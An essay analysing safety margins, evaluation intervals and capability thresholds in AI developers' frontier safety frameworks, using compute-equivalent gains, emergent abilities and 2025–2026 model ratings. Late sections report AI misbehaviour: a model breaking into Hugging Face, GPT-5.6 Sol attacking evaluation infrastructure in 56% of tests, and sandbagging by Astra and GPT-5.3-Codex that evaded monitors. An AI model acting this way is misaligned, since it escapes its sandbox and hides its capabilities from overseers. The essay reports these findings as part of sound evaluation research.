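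The Code is also backed by the European Commission, whose enforcement was to begin on August 2, 2026, and could include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but that fixing the criteria in advance keeps them from changing that level just before a release. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, so if one company finds a better way to size a safety margin, its competitors may have to adopt it.

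The effect of this duty depends on how the AI Office interprets "appropriate". For example, Anthropic's 2024 schedule needed a margin of at least 4.8-fold at ninefold yearly growth. If a company with that schedule allowed only 1.5-fold, the AI Office could tell that the margin was too small without knowing the danger level, because the schedule would permit more growth than the margin covered. But the AI Office can make that comparison only if companies report their intervals and margins as numbers, and OpenAI's public framework includes neither a compute interval nor a margin. Until the AI Office requires these numbers, the duty ensures that companies consider a margin but does not limit the size of the capability jump.

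### The case for leaving the figure open

The strongest argument against putting a number in the Code is that it would go out of date. For example, the chapter's chairs thought the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations might have been appropriate when the law passed and the threshold applied to a handful of models, but warned that it might soon become unsuitable. They wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology developed. A sixfold margin written into the Code in 2025 could have become too small within a year if progress had sped up.

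The science is also immature. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that safety benchmarks for these risks were still in development, and proposed using them together with capability triggers. This supports Anthropic's argument that nobody can yet measure a buffer with confidence. The right buffer probably differs by risk, since a capability that emerges suddenly needs a larger one than a capability that improves gradually. A company given a legal minimum may also treat it as sufficient even when its own evidence supports a larger buffer.

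These are good reasons not to fix the margin permanently, but they apply less to the interval between tests, which a developer can set without knowing where danger begins. The AI Office could publish default figures for both in its guidance, revise them each year, and require companies that depart from them to explain why.

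## Capability gains that a count of training compute can miss

The first frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all measured their evaluation intervals in effective compute. Such an interval limits capability jumps only if capability rises with the compute the developer counts. Techniques that use little compute after pretraining can raise capability without a matching rise in that count, and from 2024 reasoning models did so on a much larger scale.

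### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published post-training enhancements, including better prompts, cleaner fine-tuning data, programs that turn a model into an agent, ways of choosing among several answers, and tools such as web browsers. To compare techniques that improved scores on different benchmarks, they converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

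The gain from a technique is *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the training compute of a model that reaches some score with the technique, and *C′* is the compute a model would need to reach the same score without it. In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a copy fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions picked the best. Together they beat an ordinary fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least about 26.

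Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. The fine-tuning they needed usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so most would have fit within the 1% allowance in Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3, provided the testers knew of them. Some techniques make a model 100 times as expensive to run, but this matters less to a single attacker than to a company with millions of users.

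Fivefold and twentyfold gains are large next to a sixfold buffer. If a model falls just short of the warning level, and a customer or thief then applies a fivefold technique that the testers did not use, the model reaches about five sixths of the capability threshold with no further pretraining. A twentyfold technique would take it to more than three times the threshold. At the threefold a year that Anthropic assumed in 2024 for all post-training enhancements together, a fivefold gain takes about a year and a half.

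The comparison probably overstates the danger from most individual techniques. Testers can use the known ones themselves, so only new or neglected techniques reduce the buffer. The gains are also narrow. Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine improved its performance on maths and factual questions as much as multiplying training compute by more than 20, but didn't help with translation. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they relied on may have reported the benchmarks with the largest gains. Chain-of-thought prompting seemed equivalent to about 9 times the training compute on some maths problems, but the larger model in that comparison was undertrained for its size, and newer models showed smaller gains. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that combining several techniques gives less than the product of their separate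 gains.

The gain from turning a language model into an agent can't be expressed as a multiple of training compute. A language model without tools can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match an agent that can. This is a problem for safety frameworks because their thresholds for autonomy and hacking concern agents.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test with the best enhancements available, treat the results as a lower bound, and keep a safety buffer for techniques nobody has found yet. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, a summary from the research institute Epoch AI, applies this advice to responsible scaling policies and recommends restricting capabilities that are projected to become dangerous through future enhancements. A developer would need to forecast those gains to size such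 a buffer, but the 2023 review measured the gain from each technique at one time, not the yearly rate. Eli and Joel attempted a forecast in the same units on the Alignment Forum but described it as incomplete and full of guesswork.

### Better models from less compute

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new training techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because the data are limited and the figure varies by benchmark. If it is about right, the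 gain equals about two years of post-training progress at Anthropic's figure of threefold a year.

Such a gain barely changes a count of training compute, because post-training initially used so little of it. Before reasoning models, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Tripling the post-training compute therefore raised the total by only 2%, but Epoch thinks it helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining compute.

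Epoch cites an estimate that developers are scaling up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would grow 100-fold in eight months, while total compute would only double. A rule that requires a test when total compute has grown fourfold would first apply after about ten months, when post-training compute had grown 300-fold. Post-training would then make up most of the total, so the count would accurately reflect further growth. For the same reason, Epoch expected the fast growth to last not much more than a year.

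GPT-5 came out five months after GPT-4.5 and was considerably better, but Epoch AI thinks its final training run very likely used less compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. If Epoch is right about the compute, a developer that tested only after a rise in raw compute would have had no reason to test GPT-5.

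In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If a developer had tested a GPT-4-sized model in March 2023 and waited for raw compute to rise fourfold before testing again, it could have built a model like o3 in between, which scores 21 points higher than GPT-4 on the index.

The count is also uncertain. Epoch's comparison leaves out compute used for experiments, and Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A large model can also generate training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

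### Which rules o1 would have triggered

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index at 130.0 in June 2024. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 135.8 and o1-mini 136.6, gains of 5.8 and 6.6 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or about 3.5 points every 12 weeks. The earlier pace of 8 points a year would have added 1.8 points in 12 weeks. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview is 132.2 to 139.3, so its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been as small as 2 points or as large as 9.

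But under a framework, a developer compares its new model with its own last one, and by that measure the step was larger. OpenAI's best model in August 2024, a version of GPT-4o, scored 129.1. Five weeks later o1-mini scored 7.6 points higher, and by December the full o1 had reached 142.7.

These steps can be compared only roughly with the frameworks' multiples of effective compute. If the gain of 8 points a year before April 2024 accompanied ninefold yearly growth in effective compute, a fourfold rise is worth about 5 points and a sixfold buffer about 6.5. On the central estimates, OpenAI's first step exceeded both, and the rise from August to December was twice the buffer. However, the uncertainty intervals are wide enough that the first step might have fitted inside the buffer.

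The table shows which rules would have called for a test, if a developer in OpenAI's position had used each one alone.

| Rule for the next test | From GPT-4o to o1, August to December 2024 | From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, February to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in raw training compute | Probably no test | No test, since compute fell |
| Lower loss on general text | Probably no test | Probably no test |
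| Higher scores in risk-relevant fields | Test, if the model could reason at length | Test |
| A major algorithmic breakthrough | Test, if the company recognised it as one | Unclear, since the method was no longer new |
| Every three months | At least one test | At least one test |
| Every six months | Possibly no test | Possibly no test |

A capability-based measure of effective compute would therefore have registered both gains, but only if staff applied it to the finished model. Anthropic's version 2.0 planned to track effective compute during pretraining, which ends before reasoning training begins, so the gain from reasoning training would have counted toward the six-month limit on post-training improvements instead. Anthropic's later definition, based on automated tests in risk-relevant fields, suits reasoning models better. Its drawback is that a developer has to run the tests to learn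 the scores, whereas it knows the compute budget before training starts.

The three-month clause would have helped more than the six-month one. If a developer on a six-month schedule had tested just after the August release, its next test would have come in February 2025, after the whole 13.6-point rise. A three-month schedule would have split that rise into steps of 7.6 and 6 points, though by the rough conversion even the first step exceeded a sixfold buffer. The clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy, as the company applied it, also covered only its best existing model. Testers would have found the gain only by training that model to reason, and nobody could expect them to reproduce a competitor's unpublished method within weeks.

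Frequent releases gave some protection that the table doesn't show. OpenAI released o3 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 scored only 3 points higher than o3. A company that tested every release would have seen a moderate step to GPT-5 instead of the large one in the comparison with GPT-4.5.

The change in pace lasted. In a 2026 report, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. Two straight lines fitted those measures best, one for the slower period and one for the faster. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. A developer that used the slower period to estimate how much capability a fourfold rise in compute brings would have set its evaluation interval too long for the faster period.

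### Abilities that appear over a short range of compute

The rules so far also assume that a dangerous ability grows gradually enough for a test to detect it before it is fully developed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that seem to appear more abruptly. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Typically, models perform no better than chance across several orders of magnitude of compute, and then performance rises sharply.

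In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) describe the best-known example of a sudden gain. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that specific abilities are much harder to predict than general performance, just as daily weather is much harder to predict than seasonal averages. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

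This jump is less sudden than it looks on a graph covering many orders of magnitude. OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, so their compute is proportional to their size, and the rise from 8% to 80% took about 13 times as much compute. Testing at every fourfold increase in compute would have placed at least one test within that range, and testing at every doubling would have placed at least three. With a sixfold buffer below the largest model, the warning would have come at about 29 billion parameters, where the ability was probably already visible.

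The share of correct programs written by Google models rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. That entire gain could fall between two tests if a developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute.

The compute at which an ability appears also differs between families of models. Arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 at about 2 × 10^22 operations and in Google's LaMDA at about 10^23, a fivefold difference. A company that set its warning threshold using one family could lose most of a sixfold buffer by switching to another.

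A flat score is also weak evidence that an ability is far off. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design caused this. Google's PaLM later managed the task with a similar design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score rises. When they replotted the results with measures that record partial progress, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, they found mostly smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and his colleagues still allowed for some genuine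 discontinuities.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the mechanism in its simplest form. Let a model's underlying score rise with the logarithm of its scale *s*:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*.

If the test reports only whether *z* is above a pass mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the model has changed gradually.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tasks, where a model doesn't need to get a long answer exactly right. They did find that loss on the tasks improved while accuracy was still at chance, but they could not use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

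Later experiments found jumps that survive a change of measure:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability of the correct answer and a similar continuous measure. Both improved sharply once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, just as accuracy did.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition that differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The models fell into two groups, good and bad, even on a continuous measure of error.

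There is also evidence against sharp jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reanalysis of thousands of openly available models on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed a sharp transition. This is reassuring about typical benchmarks, but a comparison across so many models, trained in different ways, could average out a jump that happens at a different point in each model family.

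By November 2026 researchers had settled only part of the argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings during single training runs. According to the review, researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

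### What each explanation implies for a warning test

If a jump is caused by how a test is scored, better scoring can restore the advance warning. Reducing a score to pass or fail discards most of what the tester has measured. If scores rise by 10 points with every doubling of effective compute, as in the earlier example, a model 26 points short of the danger level has a sixfold buffer, while one 10 points short has only a twofold one. A pass-or-fail test set at the danger level gives both models the same result.

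Testers can also make more attempts to catch rare successes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a less than 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but about a 95% chance in 300. At the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic budgeted for its 2023 autonomy tasks, 300 tries would cost $300,000 per task, so this is practical mainly for shorter tasks or for separate stages of a long one.

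However, a model's ability to cause harm can jump even when its scores rise smoothly. An attacker who gets nine of ten essential steps right may still have no working weapon, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters in practice. Schaeffer and his colleagues' argument gives reason to hope that testers can see such a jump coming, but not to expect that the ability to cause harm will rise gradually.

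If the jump is genuine, finer scoring of the same task doesn't help, because a model below the critical point shows no ability to measure. Developers then need a warning from something that changes earlier, such as an easier task that draws on the same skills. Pretraining loss could provide this warning if abilities appear at particular loss levels, but researchers learn those levels only after some model has reached them. The results with random seeds also show that two training runs of the same size can end on different sides of a jump, so a developer that has found one model safe still has to test the next, even if it used no more compute.

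Some elicitation techniques work only on models trained with enough compute. In the results Wei and colleagues collected, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning on instructions made models trained with 7 × 10^21 operations worse and helped only when training reached 10^23, about 14 times as much compute. A technique that did nothing for the last model can therefore add a large gain to the next one, beyond the gain from the extra compute itself. Testers who drop such techniques after one failure will underestimate the new model, and retrying a prompt takes almost no compute compared with a training run.

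## Thresholds reached in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as having reached a capability threshold, which provides some evidence of how much warning their tests give. Anthropic did so for biological weapons in May 2025. OpenAI did so for cyberattacks in February 2026 and again, at a higher threshold, that summer. In between, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a large jump in how far models could get through a simulated network attack.

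Only OpenAI's September 2026 rating of its Astra model rests on a claim that the model had crossed a threshold. The other ratings were precautionary, meaning that the company could no longer show that its model was below the threshold and so treated it as having crossed. The dangerous capability may arrive much later than a precautionary rating.

### Claude Opus 4 and the biological-weapons threshold

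Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. All its earlier models had been at ASL-2, according to Fortune (2025). The relevant threshold was the ability to give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with a basic technical background.

In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which show that it has crossed it. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they typically need trials with human participants, so most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

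The most informative result came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% of the marks and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In its analysis, Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8-fold acceptable and one of fivefold or more a significant additional risk.

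| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift over internet only | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 1.53× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | Below 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | Below 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
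| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Already above it | Slightly higher |

Opus 4's 2.53-fold uplift in the planning trial was therefore still below the 2.8-fold limit for acceptable uplift, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit to rule the threshold out. That was sensible with groups this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have meant a 3.15-fold uplift.

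The two marks in this trial form a safety buffer of about 1.8-fold (5/2.8). Opus 4's uplift was 1.65 times that of Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. A model just under the 2.8 mark that made the same jump would reach about 4.6, so the buffer would have absorbed it with little to spare. The trial could not have measured a much larger jump, though. With the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given only a fourfold uplift, short of the fivefold mark. (Anthropic also had an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

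The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. No model could design DNA fragments that both assembled correctly and got past DNA suppliers' screening.

The rating of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, also depended heavily on judgment. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, too high to rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 anyway, because its uplift in the planning trial was only 1.70-fold and outside experts found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. However, the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Opus 4 received stronger safeguards even though its uplift score was on the safe side of the preset cutoff. Both decisions are defensible, but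 an outsider could not have predicted them from the preset cutoffs alone.

The safeguards were ready when Opus 4 went on sale. According to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), they included a filter and a limit on outbound traffic, which makes it harder to copy the model's weights out of Anthropic's systems. But Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the announcement, which made the standard easier to meet.

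### OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI had several months' notice that its models were approaching the High threshold for cyberattacks. In capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find hidden text, the models' scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI rated the November model below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In December, it judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High either. Seven weeks later, on February 5, 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

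OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the past cyberattacks OpenAI studied, all of which caused severe harm, each required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating a whole attack, and operating consistently. OpenAI chose one test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it called a canary threshold. A model had to pass all three tests to count as High, but passing did not prove that it had High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

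GPT-5.3-Codex improved unevenly on GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, the score rose from 87% to 90%. The gain was much larger on OpenAI's simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor in 8. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

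OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench. That test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the three-point gain is about three attempts out of 102. If that gain decided the rating, the rating could easily be due to chance. The results on simulated networks are better evidence of a real improvement, although a model needed only one success in 16 tries to pass a scenario.

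OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman went further, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'", while the company's blog post said OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence". The security firm Irregular, which tests AI models for developers, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

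The safeguards for High were in place at launch, after what OpenAI described as months of work. They included monitoring of conversations, and identity checks for people who often used the riskier capabilities. The warnings of late 2025 had worked as intended, because OpenAI had begun preparing before any model passed all the tests.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI kept releasing and testing models between February and August. In March it applied the safeguards for High to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it described as its first general-purpose model to have them. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. The UK Institute tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI therefore did not go from High to Critical without a test in between, but none of its ratings showed how far its models had moved from High toward Critical.

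Irregular's results show some of this progress. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and those for GPT-5.3-Codex come from OpenAI's February system card. GPT-5.3-Codex took only a subset of the challenges, so its results are only roughly comparable.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 94% | 100% |
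| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench) | No challenge solved | 27% | 59% |

Within seven months, models went from apparently being unable to carry out a whole attack to succeeding more than half the time. Their ability to evade detection didn't improve, so testing evasion alone would have given no warning of this jump.

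According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of August 6, after only a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements. On September 1, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

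OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical, six months after the first High rating. In those six months, effective compute would have tripled if it was growing ninefold a year, or risen ninefold if it was growing 81-fold a year. These multiples give a first rough estimate of the distance between High and Critical in cybersecurity, which OpenAI had never published. The estimate is probably too large if GPT-5.3-Codex had not really reached High in February.

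Both routes to Critical involve hardened targets, and the one based on finding unknown flaws requires success against many critical systems. OpenAI based its decision mainly on three kinds of evidence:

- **Known flaws.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.
- **Recent flaws.** OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
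- **Expert assessments.** Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

Irregular's assessment was more reserved. Irregular gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Irregular's browser test, Astra exploited a new flaw only with the browser's content sandbox switched off, whereas OpenAI's own experts saw it escape the sandbox.

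OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets and may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI's evidence is strong for the systems it describes, but one browser and one operating system are not clearly "many" critical systems. Rating Astra as Critical therefore also required some judgment, though far less than rating GPT-5.3-Codex did in February.

Irregular's results also raise a problem for warning tests in general. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. A developer that uses an easier test as a warning assumes that models will pass it before they can do the harder task. That order isn't guaranteed if people can't predict which tasks a model will find hard.

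OpenAI had to pause work because its safeguards for Critical were not ready on August 7. It released Astra less than four weeks later, on September 3. By then it had added encryption for saved copies of the model, closer monitoring and a required alignment test before internal use. It had also trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its refusals. On OpenAI's cyber tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

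These measures came after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July. At the time, OpenAI had not rated any model above High, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI later recreated the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the breach began. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. A model below the Critical threshold could therefore be more dangerous in training than one above it, because the threshold is based only on a model's capabilities and not on how it tends to behave.

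### The UK Institute's simulated network attack

AISI's tests come from outside the companies and measure capability alone. One simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

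The step count was a useful warning because it showed that Opus 4.6 already completed half the steps on average, which a test that counted only finished attacks would not have shown. About two months later, Anthropic had a model that could complete every step.

The further gain in May is less certain because the samples are small. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time by chance. Even if the gain is real, it may not reflect a large change in skill. If the 32 steps are equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30% of its attempts succeeds at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% succeeds about 98.4% of the time. Cutting the error rate per step by a little more than half therefore doubles the rate of finished attacks.

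It is harder to say what these results meant for safeguards, because Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks in its 2025 policies. It had promised only to investigate, so there was no published danger level from which to measure a buffer.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to the UK government, AISI's first trends report found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for some tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives a February estimate of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that this estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time within a 2.5-million-token limit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded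 both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately reached a similar estimate. It tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

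A developer that sizes its buffer by forecasting could lose months of warning to a revision of this size. If a company had used the eight-month estimate in November 2025 to place its warning a year ahead of a cyber threshold, a doubling time of 4.7 months would shorten that buffer to about seven months (12 × 4.7/8), or less if the newest models were on a steeper trend.

### Tests that models had outgrown

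A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. It can still show that a model is past some low level of skill, but not how far past that level it is or how close it is to the next threshold. Tests became saturated in every area where the companies had to decide on a rating.

By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4, it considered its image-based virology questions saturated, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average. Anthropic also could no longer use one of its programming tasks to rule out the autonomy checkpoint, because Opus 4 succeeded about 33% of the time, above the 20% limit. To decide whether Opus 4 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company relied partly on a survey of its own staff, all of whom said it could not.

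Some tests had no clear pass mark. To judge whether Opus 4 was near the ASL-4 threshold, Anthropic used questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10%. Sonnet 3.7 scored 41% and Opus 4 scored 45%. Anthropic took the small difference as weak evidence that Opus 4 was not a large advance over Sonnet 3.7. It also warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which each model is only slightly better than the last and nobody notices when one crosses an important threshold.

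OpenAI retired two of its tests for High, the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them by the time of Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex had already scored 90% on CVE-Bench in February, so for much of the seven months before Astra, that test could have measured little further progress toward Critical.

ExploitBench, one of the replacements, was saturated even faster. Astra scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI presents this score as an achievement in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but warns in the system card that it may be inflated because Astra's training data included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different known flaw that it recalled.

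The newer flaws give a more useful measure. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that reproduces OpenAI's scores, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original test and Astra scored 100%, so the 21.5-point gain was the largest possible. On the recent flaws, the score more than tripled, from 11.5% to 39.0%, and later models can still improve on it substantially.

In biology, the Astra system card gives an example of measuring the distance to a threshold. OpenAI has treated its recent models as High in this area, and Astra scores well above the mark on some of the tests for that level. OpenAI considered retiring these tests too. For the Critical level, it used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, based on mostly unpublished laboratory results. Astra did not reach the mark on any of the four.

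| Test | Mark for a possible Critical rating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will package | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

In the fourth test, on how viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together, lower scores are better. Astra's best score was 12.58, worse than the mark of 9.40.

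How far models appear to be from the marks depends heavily on the test. If each new model repeated Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, models would reach the mark on the mutation test in two more generations and on the coronavirus test in about fifteen. Astra showed no gain to extrapolate on the virus-shell test, where scores are closest to the mark. OpenAI calls the marks preliminary and says they are difficult to set. It set the three new ones through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the buffer in biology is still based mostly on opinion.

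SecureBio's own tests of Astra were less reassuring. The model got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two sets of virology questions, though it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two other sets of questions. One version without safeguards also produced the first answer to receive full credit on a test of evading DNA screening, but SecureBio's experts doubted whether the answer was practical. Every model in Anthropic's 2025 tests had failed at this task, although the two tests may differ.

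A low score is also weaker evidence if the model might be underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without its monitors detecting it. Some evidence suggests that models also do this unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions in areas such as biology and chemistry without an explicit reason to. Apollo also found that in some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned avoiding limits on its deployment. OpenAI did not report that Astra had underperformed on purpose in its capability tests.

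### Whether the margins worked

On a favourable reading, the frameworks worked as intended. Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra all reached customers with the safeguards their ratings required. OpenAI predicted its High rating about three months ahead. Anthropic acted on Opus 4 while the model was still below the main threshold, and Google's alerts for its Gemini models also came before it had found any model at a critical level. The rule of treating a model as over a threshold when this was uncertain also made up for imprecise tests, since the companies that followed it did not have to know exactly where the danger began.

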